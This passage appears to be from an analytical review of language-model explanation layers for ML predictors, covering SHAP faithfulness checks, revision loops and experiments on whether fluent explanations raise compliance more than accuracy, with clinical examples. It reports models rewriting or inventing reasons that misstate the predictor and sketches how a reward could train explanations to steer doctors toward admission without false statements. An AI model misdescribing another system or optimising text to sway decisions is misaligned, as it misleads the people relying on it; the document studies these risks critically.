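The attribution may also misdescribe the predictor. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which an input that matters to the prediction gets a SHAP value of exactly zero. Averaging over the orders in which inputs are added can produce such a zero. If blood pressure raised the man's risk by 0.03 whenever it was added before haemoglobin and lowered it by 0.03 whenever it was added after, its SHAP value would be zero, and a text that left it out would match the table. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a diabetes example in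 which the Shapley values (the game-theory quantity behind SHAP) make high values of one input look protective. It argues that such values are ambiguous without causal knowledge and can easily lead to wrong conclusions.

The last gap is between the text and the attribution, and most of the measurement has been done here. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the SHAP table is faithful to the predictor. Closing this gap completely would not narrow the other two, because a text can perfectly describe a misleading table about a wrong score and still read as well as any other.

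Closing one gap can even widen another. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, used three language models to explain a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In some cases where the classifier was wrong, Claude's explanation stressed the words that supported the correct label. When the researchers supplied the classifier's actual prediction, Claude changed the label in its text and left most of the reasoning as it was. The explanation was closer to the truth about the review and further from what the classifier had computed, so it would have been little use to anyone trying to find out why the classifier failed. (The other two language models did not do this, and all three are now old.)

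### How a program checks the text against the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison of text and table. Applied to the man with black stools, their method works like this:

1. The explanation layer writes its paragraph from the SHAP table.
2. A second language model receives the paragraph and a list of the predictor's inputs, but no SHAP values. For each input that the paragraph mentions, it extracts a rank (how important the paragraph makes the input sound), a sign (whether the input raises or lowers the risk) and a value (the reading, if the paragraph gives one).
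3. A few lines of ordinary code compare each extracted item with the table.
4. The code calculates a separate accuracy for rank, sign and value.

The formula is the same for all three:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{inputs whose item matches the table}}{\text{inputs for which the text gives that item}}$$

If a paragraph described the man's normal blood pressure as raising his risk, the sign accuracy would be 2/3. If urea came before blood pressure in the text, and the second model treated that order as the ranking, the rank accuracy would be 1/3, because swapping two inputs puts both in the wrong place. A doctor would hardly notice the swap. A paragraph with no readings would have no values to get wrong, so vague texts have an advantage.

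The extraction step seems reliable enough to build on. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran it on 60 texts written from deliberately scrambled tables, and it flagged all 60. They also ran it on 60 explanations they had written by hand. It flagged eight, and seven of those were wrong or ambiguous, which suggests that the task is hard for people.

The December 2024 results are dated but give a baseline. Across four language models, error rates were 0.4% to 4% for signs, up to 4% for values, and 2.5% to 18% for ranks. The human writers did about as well.

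In a second experiment, with more worrying results, the researchers gave the same models the table with its signs reversed, so that scoring goals seemed to hurt a team's chance of an award. In 15% to 31% of cases, the models followed general knowledge instead of the table and restored the original direction in their text. This matters most when a predictor has picked up something odd, because an auditor would most want to read about that.

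### What a revision loop repaired

He and Martens used the check to correct texts as well as score them. They started with 100 explanations from an older DeepSeek model, covering exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and stroke. To leave room for improvement, they had generated four batches and kept the worst. About 5% of the individual ranks, signs and values were wrong, but the errors were spread out, so 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one.

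In the simplest version of the loop, the checker reports which input has an error and what kind of error it is, but not the right answer. A language model that still has the original table then rewrites the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of texts with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. (The count started at 30 rather than 31 because the checker read one text differently the second time.) When five different models extracted the items and voted, one text with errors was left.

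A fuller version adds a critic, which looks up the correct entry and states the change to make. Weaker models needed the critic. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 14 texts still had errors after two revisions without the critic, compared with 5 with it.

The loop mostly corrected slips with no obvious cause and places where the text had replaced a surprising attribution with common sense. In one case, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing in the table but lowered it in the text. The remaining disagreements were largely about language. It is unclear, for example, whether an input that "slightly" improved the odds mattered more than one that gave a "minor" boost, and ten rounds of revision did not settle it.

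He and Martens also tested an agent that looked only for awkward transitions and poor flow, and it made things worse. After revision, 28 of the 100 texts still had errors with Claude, and 47 did with Mistral Medium 3.1. For example, the agent would suggest grouping all the favourable factors together, which reads better but puts the factors out of rank order. Developers who choose prose for its fluency should probably expect some errors of this kind.

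The best results need careful reading for two reasons. First, because the earlier validation had found no errors that the checker missed, the researchers set such errors aside, so "3 left" means that the checker detected three remaining errors. Second, the loop improves whatever the checker can detect. Some revised texts gained phrases such as "the second most impactful factor", which made the ranking easier to extract. These phrases may also help human readers, but the loop would have added them even if they didn't.

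The newest figures come from Van den Bulck and colleagues, who tested single attempts without a revision loop. Across their four datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right sign for 98.6% of the inputs, GPT-4.1 for 94.4% and GPT-4o-mini for 71.2%. Most of the sign errors (86%) presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. When the predictor marked a student as likely to fail even though all three leading inputs favoured the student, two of the models invented reasons, telling students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". An automated check would catch most of this, and better models make fewer such errors. For an integrator who uses a strong model and a revision loop, the gap between text and attribution is already small and will likely shrink further.

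### Full marks for all three texts

The check would give identical results for all three explanations of the man with black stools. From each one, the second model should extract haemoglobin (11.8) as the first factor, raising the risk; blood pressure (124) as the second, lowering it; and urea (22) as the third, raising it. Each text would score 100% for rank, sign and value, so the revision loop would return all three unchanged.

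The check does not cover the parts where the explanations differ. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call the added reasons "assumptions" and exclude them from faithfulness because the table contains nothing to compare them with. They tried to score the assumptions separately by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. This worked on isolated sentences that the researchers had altered to sound unreasonable, but not on reasons taken from explanations of the reversed tables. A better measure would not help here, because each remark about the man is reasonable on its own and the steering comes from how the remarks are paired with the numbers.

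A sensible rule would require the recommendation to agree with the cut-off. It would catch the second text, which recommends sending home a man whose score implies admission, and perhaps the third. The integrator could instead delete the last sentence of each text, which gives the instruction. But the first text would still describe a man who is losing blood, and the second a man with an old anaemia who ought to drink more water. If Teigen is right that people hear recommendations in the choice of words, readers would still get much of the advice from these descriptions.

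In real systems, an explanation's tone can vary while the attributions stay fixed. Van den Bulck and colleagues counted positive and negative words in explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for school pupils. When they changed the pupil's stated sex from girl to boy and kept everything else the same, including the SHAP values, the positive share of these words fell on average from about 72% to 68%. The shift was small, and nobody tested whether it affected readers. But the predictor had not used the pupil's sex, and its accuracy did not differ significantly between girls and boys.

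A perfect faithfulness score rules out one way of misleading the doctor, but it does not show that the text is neutral, because texts that favour different actions can all get a perfect score.

### The case for prose

A bare chart is not neutral either, because someone decides how many bars it shows and readers add their own interpretations. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants took the sign and size of an input's contribution as a guide to which way to change that input, which attributions do not show. When given curves of how the prediction changes as one input varies, all the participants tried to infer from the slope or shape which inputs mattered most. The heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) mostly liked SHAP charts for a quick overview, but one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was, and another wanted normal ranges added.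 Accompanying text can explain the value and give the ranges. On helping people make sense of a prediction, *NEURON*'s narratives scored 0.793 against 0.270 for raw SHAP output, a lead about twice as large as their overall lead.

Doctors also select and colour what they explain. Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai (2025), in *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations*, analysed a handful of medical dialogues, some real and some from a textbook. Speakers backed a judgment with at most three facts and rarely stated the general rule connecting the facts to the judgment. They hinted at the rule, as when a doctor called a patient's oxygen "a bit lower than one would expect". Listing every fact and rule would be too much for a 20-minute consultation.

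Berman and colleagues applied this in their design for a Swedish tool that predicts the results of spinal surgery. The text may call a patient "relatively young" only if the predictor has learned that age affects the outcome and the patient's age is statistically low. They left out causal reasons because these could mislead readers about how the predictor works. "Relatively young" is still an interpretation, but a fixed rule ties it to the predictor. A similar rule would remove the remarks about dehydration and hidden blood loss from the man's explanation.

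An integrator who tunes the text for a perfect faithfulness score could also end up deleting useful information. Suppose the patient's notes mention a blood thinner, which the predictor does not use. "He also takes a blood thinner, which this estimate ignores" may be the most valuable sentence an explanation layer could write, because it shows the doctor where the predictor's score falls short. He and Martens would count that sentence as a faithfulness problem, since the blood thinner is not in the SHAP table.

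A chart's main advantage over prose is that it uses the same selection rule for every patient. If it always shows the three largest attributions, the doctor can learn what it leaves out. A paragraph may mention one patient's blood thinner and omit the next patient's, and the doctor can't tell from the paragraph alone whether something was omitted.

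## Whether written explanations change people's decisions

The three accurate texts about the man with black stools recommend different actions, but the difference matters only if doctors act on what they read. Most experiments on this question compare people who see only a prediction with people who also see a written explanation of it. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

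### Accuracy, confidence and compliance

An explanation can raise any one of accuracy, confidence and compliance while leaving the other two unchanged. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, confidence is how sure people say they are, and compliance is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice.

Suppose a predictor is right about 70 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, doctors follow it for 60 of those 70 patients and for 15 of the 30 it gets wrong. They make 75 right decisions, 60 by following good advice and 15 by rejecting bad advice. An explanation then persuades them to follow the predictor for three more patients in each group. Compliance rises from 75 to 81, but the three extra mistakes cancel the three extra successes, and accuracy stays at 75. In general:

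$$\text{accuracy} = a f + (1 - a) c$$

Here a is how often the AI is right, f is the share of its right answers that people follow, and c is the share of its wrong answers that people correct. An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad raises both f and c, while one that only makes the advice more convincing raises f and lowers c.

Unlike a hospital log, a randomized experiment can show how much of people's compliance comes from the written explanation, because the groups should contain about the same number of people who would have agreed anyway.

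### 48 proposals at MIT Solve

The largest test in real work took place at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social ventures. In its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal was good enough for the next round. GPT-4 had recommended passing or failing each proposal. The researchers showed evaluators no recommendation, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with GPT-4's reasons. Each evaluator worked under two of the conditions.

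The first version of *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) mainly reported what evaluators did rather than whether they were right, and the paper's conclusions have since changed considerably. In that version, evaluators failed proposals 9 percentage points more often with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice included written reasons. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on a subjective criterion, adding reasons raised compliance by 12 points. Reasons made no difference when GPT-4 passed a proposal or failed it on an objective criterion. *The Future of Decision-Making*, a summary for executives from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, called the version with reasons "particularly effective", which treats compliance as accuracy.

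The next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), added a measure of quality and found that both AI groups screened better than people working alone. The reasons increased compliance but did not improve quality any further.

The 2026 version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports a still more negative result. Bare recommendations improved decision quality, as judged by an independent expert panel, but recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject, even when it was wrong, so they turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to fewer "productive overrides", in which an evaluator notices a bad recommendation and goes against it.

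One early result seems to contradict this. In the 2024 version, mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode GPT-4 more often, especially when they had its full explanation. But evaluators chose how closely to look, and those who already doubted GPT-4 may have clicked more. The explanations could still have discouraged checking on average.

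*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone on the 2026 version, reports roughly 75% agreement with GPT-4 in both AI groups, compared with 54% among evaluators who never saw its recommendations. If those figures are right, the reasons mostly changed which recommendations evaluators followed, with more agreement on rejections and presumably less on passes, and hardly changed how often they agreed with GPT-4 overall. An organisation that monitored only the overall agreement rate would have missed this shift.

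The experiment is good evidence that adding text to a fixed recommendation can change real decisions. It is indirect evidence about a pipeline in which one model explains another's output, because GPT-4 both judged the proposals and explained its judgments. The benchmark was also expert opinion rather than the ventures' later results, whereas a hospital can eventually find out whether a patient needed treatment.

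### Showing the prediction before the explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, in which the student picks the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation. They could revise their answer after each step and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 every time.

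| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they also saw an explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The figures combine two kinds of explanation, a paragraph from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a heatmap from a separate vision model, so they don't show whether the paragraph raised confidence. No control group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, and a third look alone might have raised confidence. With only 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in accuracy.

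The students also committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas a doctor using a stacked pipeline usually does not. When the AI disagreed with them, the students who were least confident in their first answer switched to its answer 82% of the time, and the most confident did so 36% of the time. An explanation may therefore have more influence on a doctor who has not yet formed a view, although the researchers measured these switches before the explanation appeared.

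In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues compared separate groups of 20 students and chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether or not they also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Students with the written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while students with the probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences in correction rates just missed statistical significance, so it would be worth repeating the comparison with more students.

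The experiment by Marusich and colleagues on exam results and incomes was much larger. They expected more persuasive explanations to raise compliance and lower accuracy. Compliance rose with the neutral explanation, but the rise tapered off with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because readers found the overselling unconvincing. An integrator who removes loaded language from the prompt may therefore leave much of the rise in compliance in place.

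It is odd that accuracy did not rise as well. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so following it more often should have helped. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra compliance came in cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The formula shows how little accuracy would have changed even if the extra compliance had been evenly spread. If an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong, accuracy rises by only:

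$$0.7 \times 5 - 0.3 \times 5 = 2 \text{ points}$$

Each explanation style had 80 readers, who made 20 decisions each, so the margin of error when comparing two groups is at least 3 points. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

Marusich and colleagues found no sign that explanations affected calibration, the match between how confident people were and how often they were right. This is compatible with the puzzle result, in which average confidence rose, because people can become surer of every answer, right or wrong, while their surest answers remain the ones most likely to be right.

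Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been correct, which gave them a chance to notice if a fluent adviser was often wrong. A doctor who sends a patient home may wait weeks for that feedback or never get it, so explanations may raise compliance more in ordinary work than they did in this study.

### A stacked pipeline with language models as readers

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested an actual pipeline in which a language model explains another model's forecasts. The forecasting model predicts a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks' use, the time of year and public holidays. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to the forecast, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 turns those values into at most six bullet points. The same two language models then stood in for human readers and made 2,730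 judgments about the forecasts, some with the bullet points and some without. They were given the SHAP values in both conditions.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Say how the forecast would change if some inputs changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error of a new forecast after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
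| Recognise a forecast made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The first three differences could be due to chance, but the last is important. The researchers altered the household's past consumption data so that winter weeks looked too low and summer weeks too high, then ran the predictor on the false figures. The language model described the forecast and its attributions faithfully. With that description, readers detected half as many of the bad forecasts.

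On unaltered weeks, the share of forecasts that readers correctly called reliable rose from 95.0% to 98.3% with the text. But the text also made readers more likely to call unreliable forecasts reliable, so it seems to have increased their acceptance of the forecasts without helping them tell good ones from bad.

A hospital could face the same problem if someone entered the man's haemoglobin in the wrong unit. The predictor would calculate a risk from the false reading, and SHAP would attribute most of that risk to haemoglobin. The explanation layer could then write a sensible paragraph about severe anaemia, which would pass a faithfulness check.

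Lukassen and colleagues also gave some readers a text about a different week, to test whether content mattered. Average confidence was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one, and accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. The researchers conclude that having a text raised confidence, whatever it said. The data suggest this but are not conclusive, because the difference between the wrong text and no text just missed statistical significance.

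The obvious weakness is that the readers were language models. Lukassen and colleagues think the effects may be larger in people, because fluent writing impresses them more easily. But people may also gain more from the text, since many of them cannot read a table of SHAP values as a language model can. In XAIstories, for instance, lay readers understood a credit assessment far better from a story than from a chart.

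Language models can also be poor substitutes for people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people and a language model received the same kind of explanations and judged whether short posts were AI-written. The language model was right 76.4% of the time and the people 51.3%, barely better than chance. The electricity study therefore gives strong evidence about the pipeline's design but only weak evidence about how a person would respond to it.

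### Explanations that improved accuracy

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment had a very different result from their first two. They gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
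| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. By the formula, 16 of those points came from following more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The students who saw these explanations were also the only group to beat ChatGPT-5's own 60%, which a student could have matched by copying every answer. Each group again had only 20 students, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

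An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of an explanation against the passage and may spot the mistake in a bad argument. The risk score for the man with black stools is harder to check. A doctor can confirm that his haemoglobin is 11.8, but there is no step-by-step reasoning from that number to the 12% risk for her to follow. Even on the LSAT, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

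Experts also benefited from explanations they could check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents in trivia tournaments and made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Each team agreed on its own answer first, then saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations. When an explanation cited specific clues in the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often.

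The researchers did not assign explanations to the agents, so the explanations that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. No team saw answers without explanations. Gor and colleagues also found that people trusted explanations with features such as quotations, while other features, such as coherent reasoning, predicted a correct answer. Citing good evidence may therefore help readers, but they may be misled by evidence that adds nothing to the argument.

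These players were more often too sceptical than too trusting. They missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion in 1.7%. The miss rate rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents agreed with the team's wrong first answer. In a stacked pipeline, a text that supports a doctor's mistaken first impression could similarly keep the doctor from correcting it, even if the score beside the text contradicts that impression.

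Shu and colleagues went further and trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. Their main task was deciding whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The explanations were lists of things to look for and never stated a verdict. The training had three steps:

1. People made about 21,000 decisions about posts, each with an explanation beside it, and the researchers recorded whether they were right.
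2. The researchers trained a small model, the simulator, to predict what a person would decide after seeing a given post and explanation.
3. A language model, Qwen 3.6, wrote many explanations, and the training rewarded those that the simulator expected to produce a correct decision.

The main part of the reward is:

$$r = \log S(a = y \mid x, e)$$

The simulator estimates the probability that a person who sees a given post and explanation will make a particular decision. In a randomised experiment with 1,277 new participants, people who read the trained explanations were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who read explanations from the untrained model and 50.2% for those who read no explanation. On a second task, identifying an American politician's party from a speech, people were right 61.7% of the time with trained explanations and 50.7% with the speech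 alone.

Training on people's preferences was much less useful. Shu and colleagues collected almost 19,000 judgments about which of two explanations people preferred and trained another version on them. People who read that version's explanations scored no higher than 55.2%.

In one example, an AI-written post describes its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation can accurately point to either the phrase's neat balance, which suggests an AI, or its informal emotion, which suggests a person. Explanations from the untrained model and the other comparison versions pointed towards AI authorship for fewer than 40% of the AI-written posts, compared with 81.4% for explanations from the trained model. The training seems to have worked largely by making the explanations suggest the right answer more often.

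That makes the result less reassuring for a stacked pipeline. No group saw the language model's bare verdict, so the experiment does not show whether a trained explanation is better than simply giving people the answer. The method would also work for other goals. If "admit" replaced the correct decision y in the reward, the same simulator could be used to train the explanation layer to get more patients admitted, whether or not they needed it, without any false statement. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to reason out the best investigation, but an integrator with enough records of doctors' decisions could find the most effective text by training.

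### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between the tasks where accuracy rose and those where it did not is whether readers could check the explanation against something in front of them. Accuracy rose on logic questions and on judging short texts, where the evidence was text on the screen. It did not rise on visual puzzles, where students had to turn sentences back into shapes, or on forecasts of exam results and incomes, where even a sound argument leaves the outcome uncertain. Most predictors in stacked pipelines also forecast uncertain outcomes.

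Unlike most of these participants, a doctor can examine the patient. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by complementing information participants already had, although participants undervalued the explanations. A text that states which inputs the predictor used could help a doctor in the same way, by letting her add information the predictor did not use.

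Much of the apparent conflict also comes from studies measuring different outcomes. Adding text raised compliance in the income and exam experiment, and for some recommendations at MIT Solve, but did not improve accuracy. A developer who measured only compliance would have called both a success. Confidence is also a poor substitute for accuracy, since it rose in the first puzzle experiment while accuracy stayed flat.

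It is unclear how much expertise matters. The 2024 MIT Solve analysis found similar effects on 72 experts and 156 other screeners, although "expert" meant someone affiliated with the organisation as an employee, sponsor or reviewer. The trivia players were experts in a stronger sense and tended to trust the AI too little, but the most skilled teams were also especially likely to keep a wrong answer that an agent had confirmed. Studies of physicians, including experiments on skin disease, test the effect of medical expertise more directly.

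Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it. Lane and Boussioux (2025), in a working paper with the same title as the 2025 conference version, link the effect at MIT Solve to the high cognitive load of rapid screening. That fits Aghion and Tirole's account of a busy superior who approves what she has no time to check. But the trivia teams also played under pressure and still rejected plenty of advice, perhaps because they had to agree on their own answer first. To settle this, an experiment would need to vary the time available, with and without the text.

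The age of the language models is another possible reason. The MIT Solve, income and electricity experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the puzzle explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two clearest gains in accuracy came with the newer ChatGPT-5 and Qwen 3.6. Newer models may write more useful explanations, but this can't be the whole reason, because Qwen 3.6 barely helped anyone without the special training.

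Nearly all of these experiments also used text that supported the AI's prediction, so they can detect amplification but not substitution. The exceptions are the texts about the wrong week in the electricity study, but those were given to language models that had to estimate an error and had no recommendation to follow. None of these studies tested whether doctors would book the endoscopy for the man with black stools because the text suggested it.

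## Clinical decision support

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a real stacked pipeline with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The researchers trained image classifiers to diagnose skin disease from photographs, then used GPT-4V, an early language model that can read images, to explain each diagnosis.

### A prompt that allowed no disagreement

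GPT-4V received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis. The prompt told it to give the reason for that diagnosis in short bullet points and list only criteria it was certain of. The prompt included no heatmap or other record of what the classifier had used, so GPT-4V gave reasons for the diagnosis without reporting how the classifier had reached it.

In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. GPT-4V's text supported the mistake with the statement that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely contained invented clinical signs, but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. They also concede that their prompt may have made the tone more confident. A prompt that also asked for evidence against the diagnosis would presumably have produced quite different text about the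 same mole.

### What lay readers gained and lost

Each lay participant judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence, while the other groups also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images or GPT-4V's text. The table shows the change from participants' unaided accuracy, in percentage points.

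| Shown with the diagnosis | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every format that increased the gain also increased the loss, and the loss was always about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. This pattern would result if the formats differed mainly in how strongly they made people follow the classifier. After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated that the text added 4.8 points to the loss compared with the bare diagnosis, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 9.3.

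The losses look worse than the gains partly because lay participants were right about 70% of the time unaided. If that held for both kinds of photograph, a correct diagnosis could fix at most 30 answers in 100, while a wrong one could make up to 70 wrong.

With ten correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, the text still came out ahead:

$$\frac{10 \times 13.4 - 2 \times 21.1}{12} \approx 7.7$$

The same calculation for the bare diagnosis gives about 4.7. The text's 3-point advantage is uncertain because the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. It also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the classifier was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the text would do more harm than good once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%.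 A classifier that did well in development could approach that level on unfamiliar patients without the text becoming any less fluent.

Poor explanations did not deter lay readers. The text's advantage over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations that three dermatologists rated low. When the classifier was wrong, the text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

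*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under the title *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main figures for lay readers match the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

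### Physicians on a task they mostly failed

The physicians had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without a patient history or an examination. Unaided, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The classifier was right in roughly 79% of cases, and access to it raised the physicians' accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

Physicians who saw only the predicted diagnosis gained 25.8 points, while those who also read GPT-4V's text gained 17.7. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That ranking matches the results, but the 8-point gap in the preprint was not statistically significant, with a margin of error running from a 21-point disadvantage for the text to a 4-point advantage.

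Wrong diagnoses changed the physicians' accuracy by about 2 points at most, whatever accompanied them. Xu and colleagues call this resilience and attribute it to expertise. They may be right, but the physicians' accuracy also had little room to fall. If they were also right 11.5% of the time on these photographs, wrong diagnoses could lower their accuracy by no more than 11.5 points. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another. A physician who mistook Lyme disease for eczema and then accepted the classifier's mistaken diagnosis of a skin lymphoma would count as unaffected, although the patient would face very different tests.

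The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of "deferential" participants, those who were never right when the classifier was wrong, was about 7 percentage points higher among the students.

This measure has a similar weakness, because each physician saw only two or three photographs that the classifier misdiagnosed. A physician who ignored the classifier and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would have about a 75% chance of missing all of them and being labelled deferential. A lay participant who also ignored it, with a 70% chance of being right on each of two photographs, would have only a 9% chance of being labelled deferential. The label is therefore much more informative about the public than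 about doctors. The study also found that deferential people were less accurate to begin with, but this partly follows from how the label is defined, because weaker participants are more likely to miss those photographs with or without AI.

The text seemed to help physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without any AI. With the text, more confident physicians were more often right, although a correlation cannot show whether someone who feels 80% sure is right 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and thought harder as a result.

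### Seeing the diagnosis first

Half the participants in each study made their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. The others saw the classifier's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, but showing the AI's diagnosis first tended to increase the share of participants who deferred to it.

Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment for other differences. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that read GPT-4V's text. Lead author Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that text shown first "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians. But the study divided 153 physicians among eight conditions, or about 19 per condition, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four people. That result is enough to justify a larger experiment, and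 perhaps the authors' advice that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

### Why the study could find only amplification

For lay readers, the result is a clear case of amplification. The classifier's diagnosis was available with and without GPT-4V's text, and people followed it more when they had the text. The text, which always supported the classifier's answer, therefore shifted real authority from the lay reader to the classifier.

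Reading the text may have led physicians to follow the classifier less. Those who read it improved less than those who didn't, and because the classifier was mostly right, following it less would have had that effect. The reasons in the text may have given physicians something to argue with, or the difference may be due to chance.

Neither experiment could have detected substitution, however many people took part. GPT-4V had to explain the label it received, so it never recommended a biopsy for a mole the classifier had called harmless, and it never warned that the classifier might be wrong.

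### A pipeline with room to recommend

Developers of clinical pipelines often give the language model more freedom. In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) built a predictor from the records of 30,021 Swedish patients with heart failure. It estimates the chance that a patient will die within a year of leaving hospital, which helps identify candidates for home care. GPT-4.1 then writes about the patient in response to four prompts, which the developers call agents. It describes how certain the prediction is, explains the costs and benefits, suggests tests or checks that could reduce the uncertainty, and gives advice on future care.

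This is a true stacked pipeline, and its last two agents could produce substitution, because a mortality score does not imply any particular blood test or care plan. Three clinicians, one of whom had helped develop the method, reviewed the output. Their feedback was mostly positive, but they asked for better technical accuracy on the more speculative tasks. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the text changed anyone's decisions.

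The agent that explains costs and benefits relies on a table that clinicians on the project drew up. Negative numbers are benefits. Adding the table's entries for quality of life gives these totals:

| | Home care | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Patient dies within a year | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Patient survives the year | −0.5 | 0 |

Home care has the better total in both rows, and the table's figures for healthcare costs follow the same pattern. With these numbers, home care is preferable whatever score the predictor gives a patient. Yu and colleagues present the figures as an illustration, and a hospital would choose its own. But a language model that faithfully explained this trade-off would lean towards home care every time, and a doctor who read only the explanation could mistake that preference for a finding about the patient. Whoever filled in the table would hold most of the authority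 over the choice.

### GutGPT in simulated emergencies

GutGPT, the system for bleeding patients, could also show substitution, since it combines a risk score with treatment advice from guidelines. In a randomised trial by Rajashekar and colleagues, doctors and medical students managed simulated patients using the same bleeding-risk predictor, with or without the language model's chat interface. Those without it had the risk dashboard and a search engine. Participants worked in teams and had an electronic health record, a setting closer to an emergency department than a photograph on a web page is.

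The chat interface made the system easier to use. Many participants initially doubted that AI support was reliable, but their trust grew as they used GutGPT and saw answers with detailed citations. In interviews, they described using it somewhat like a team member, to confirm a first intuition or help with a borderline decision.

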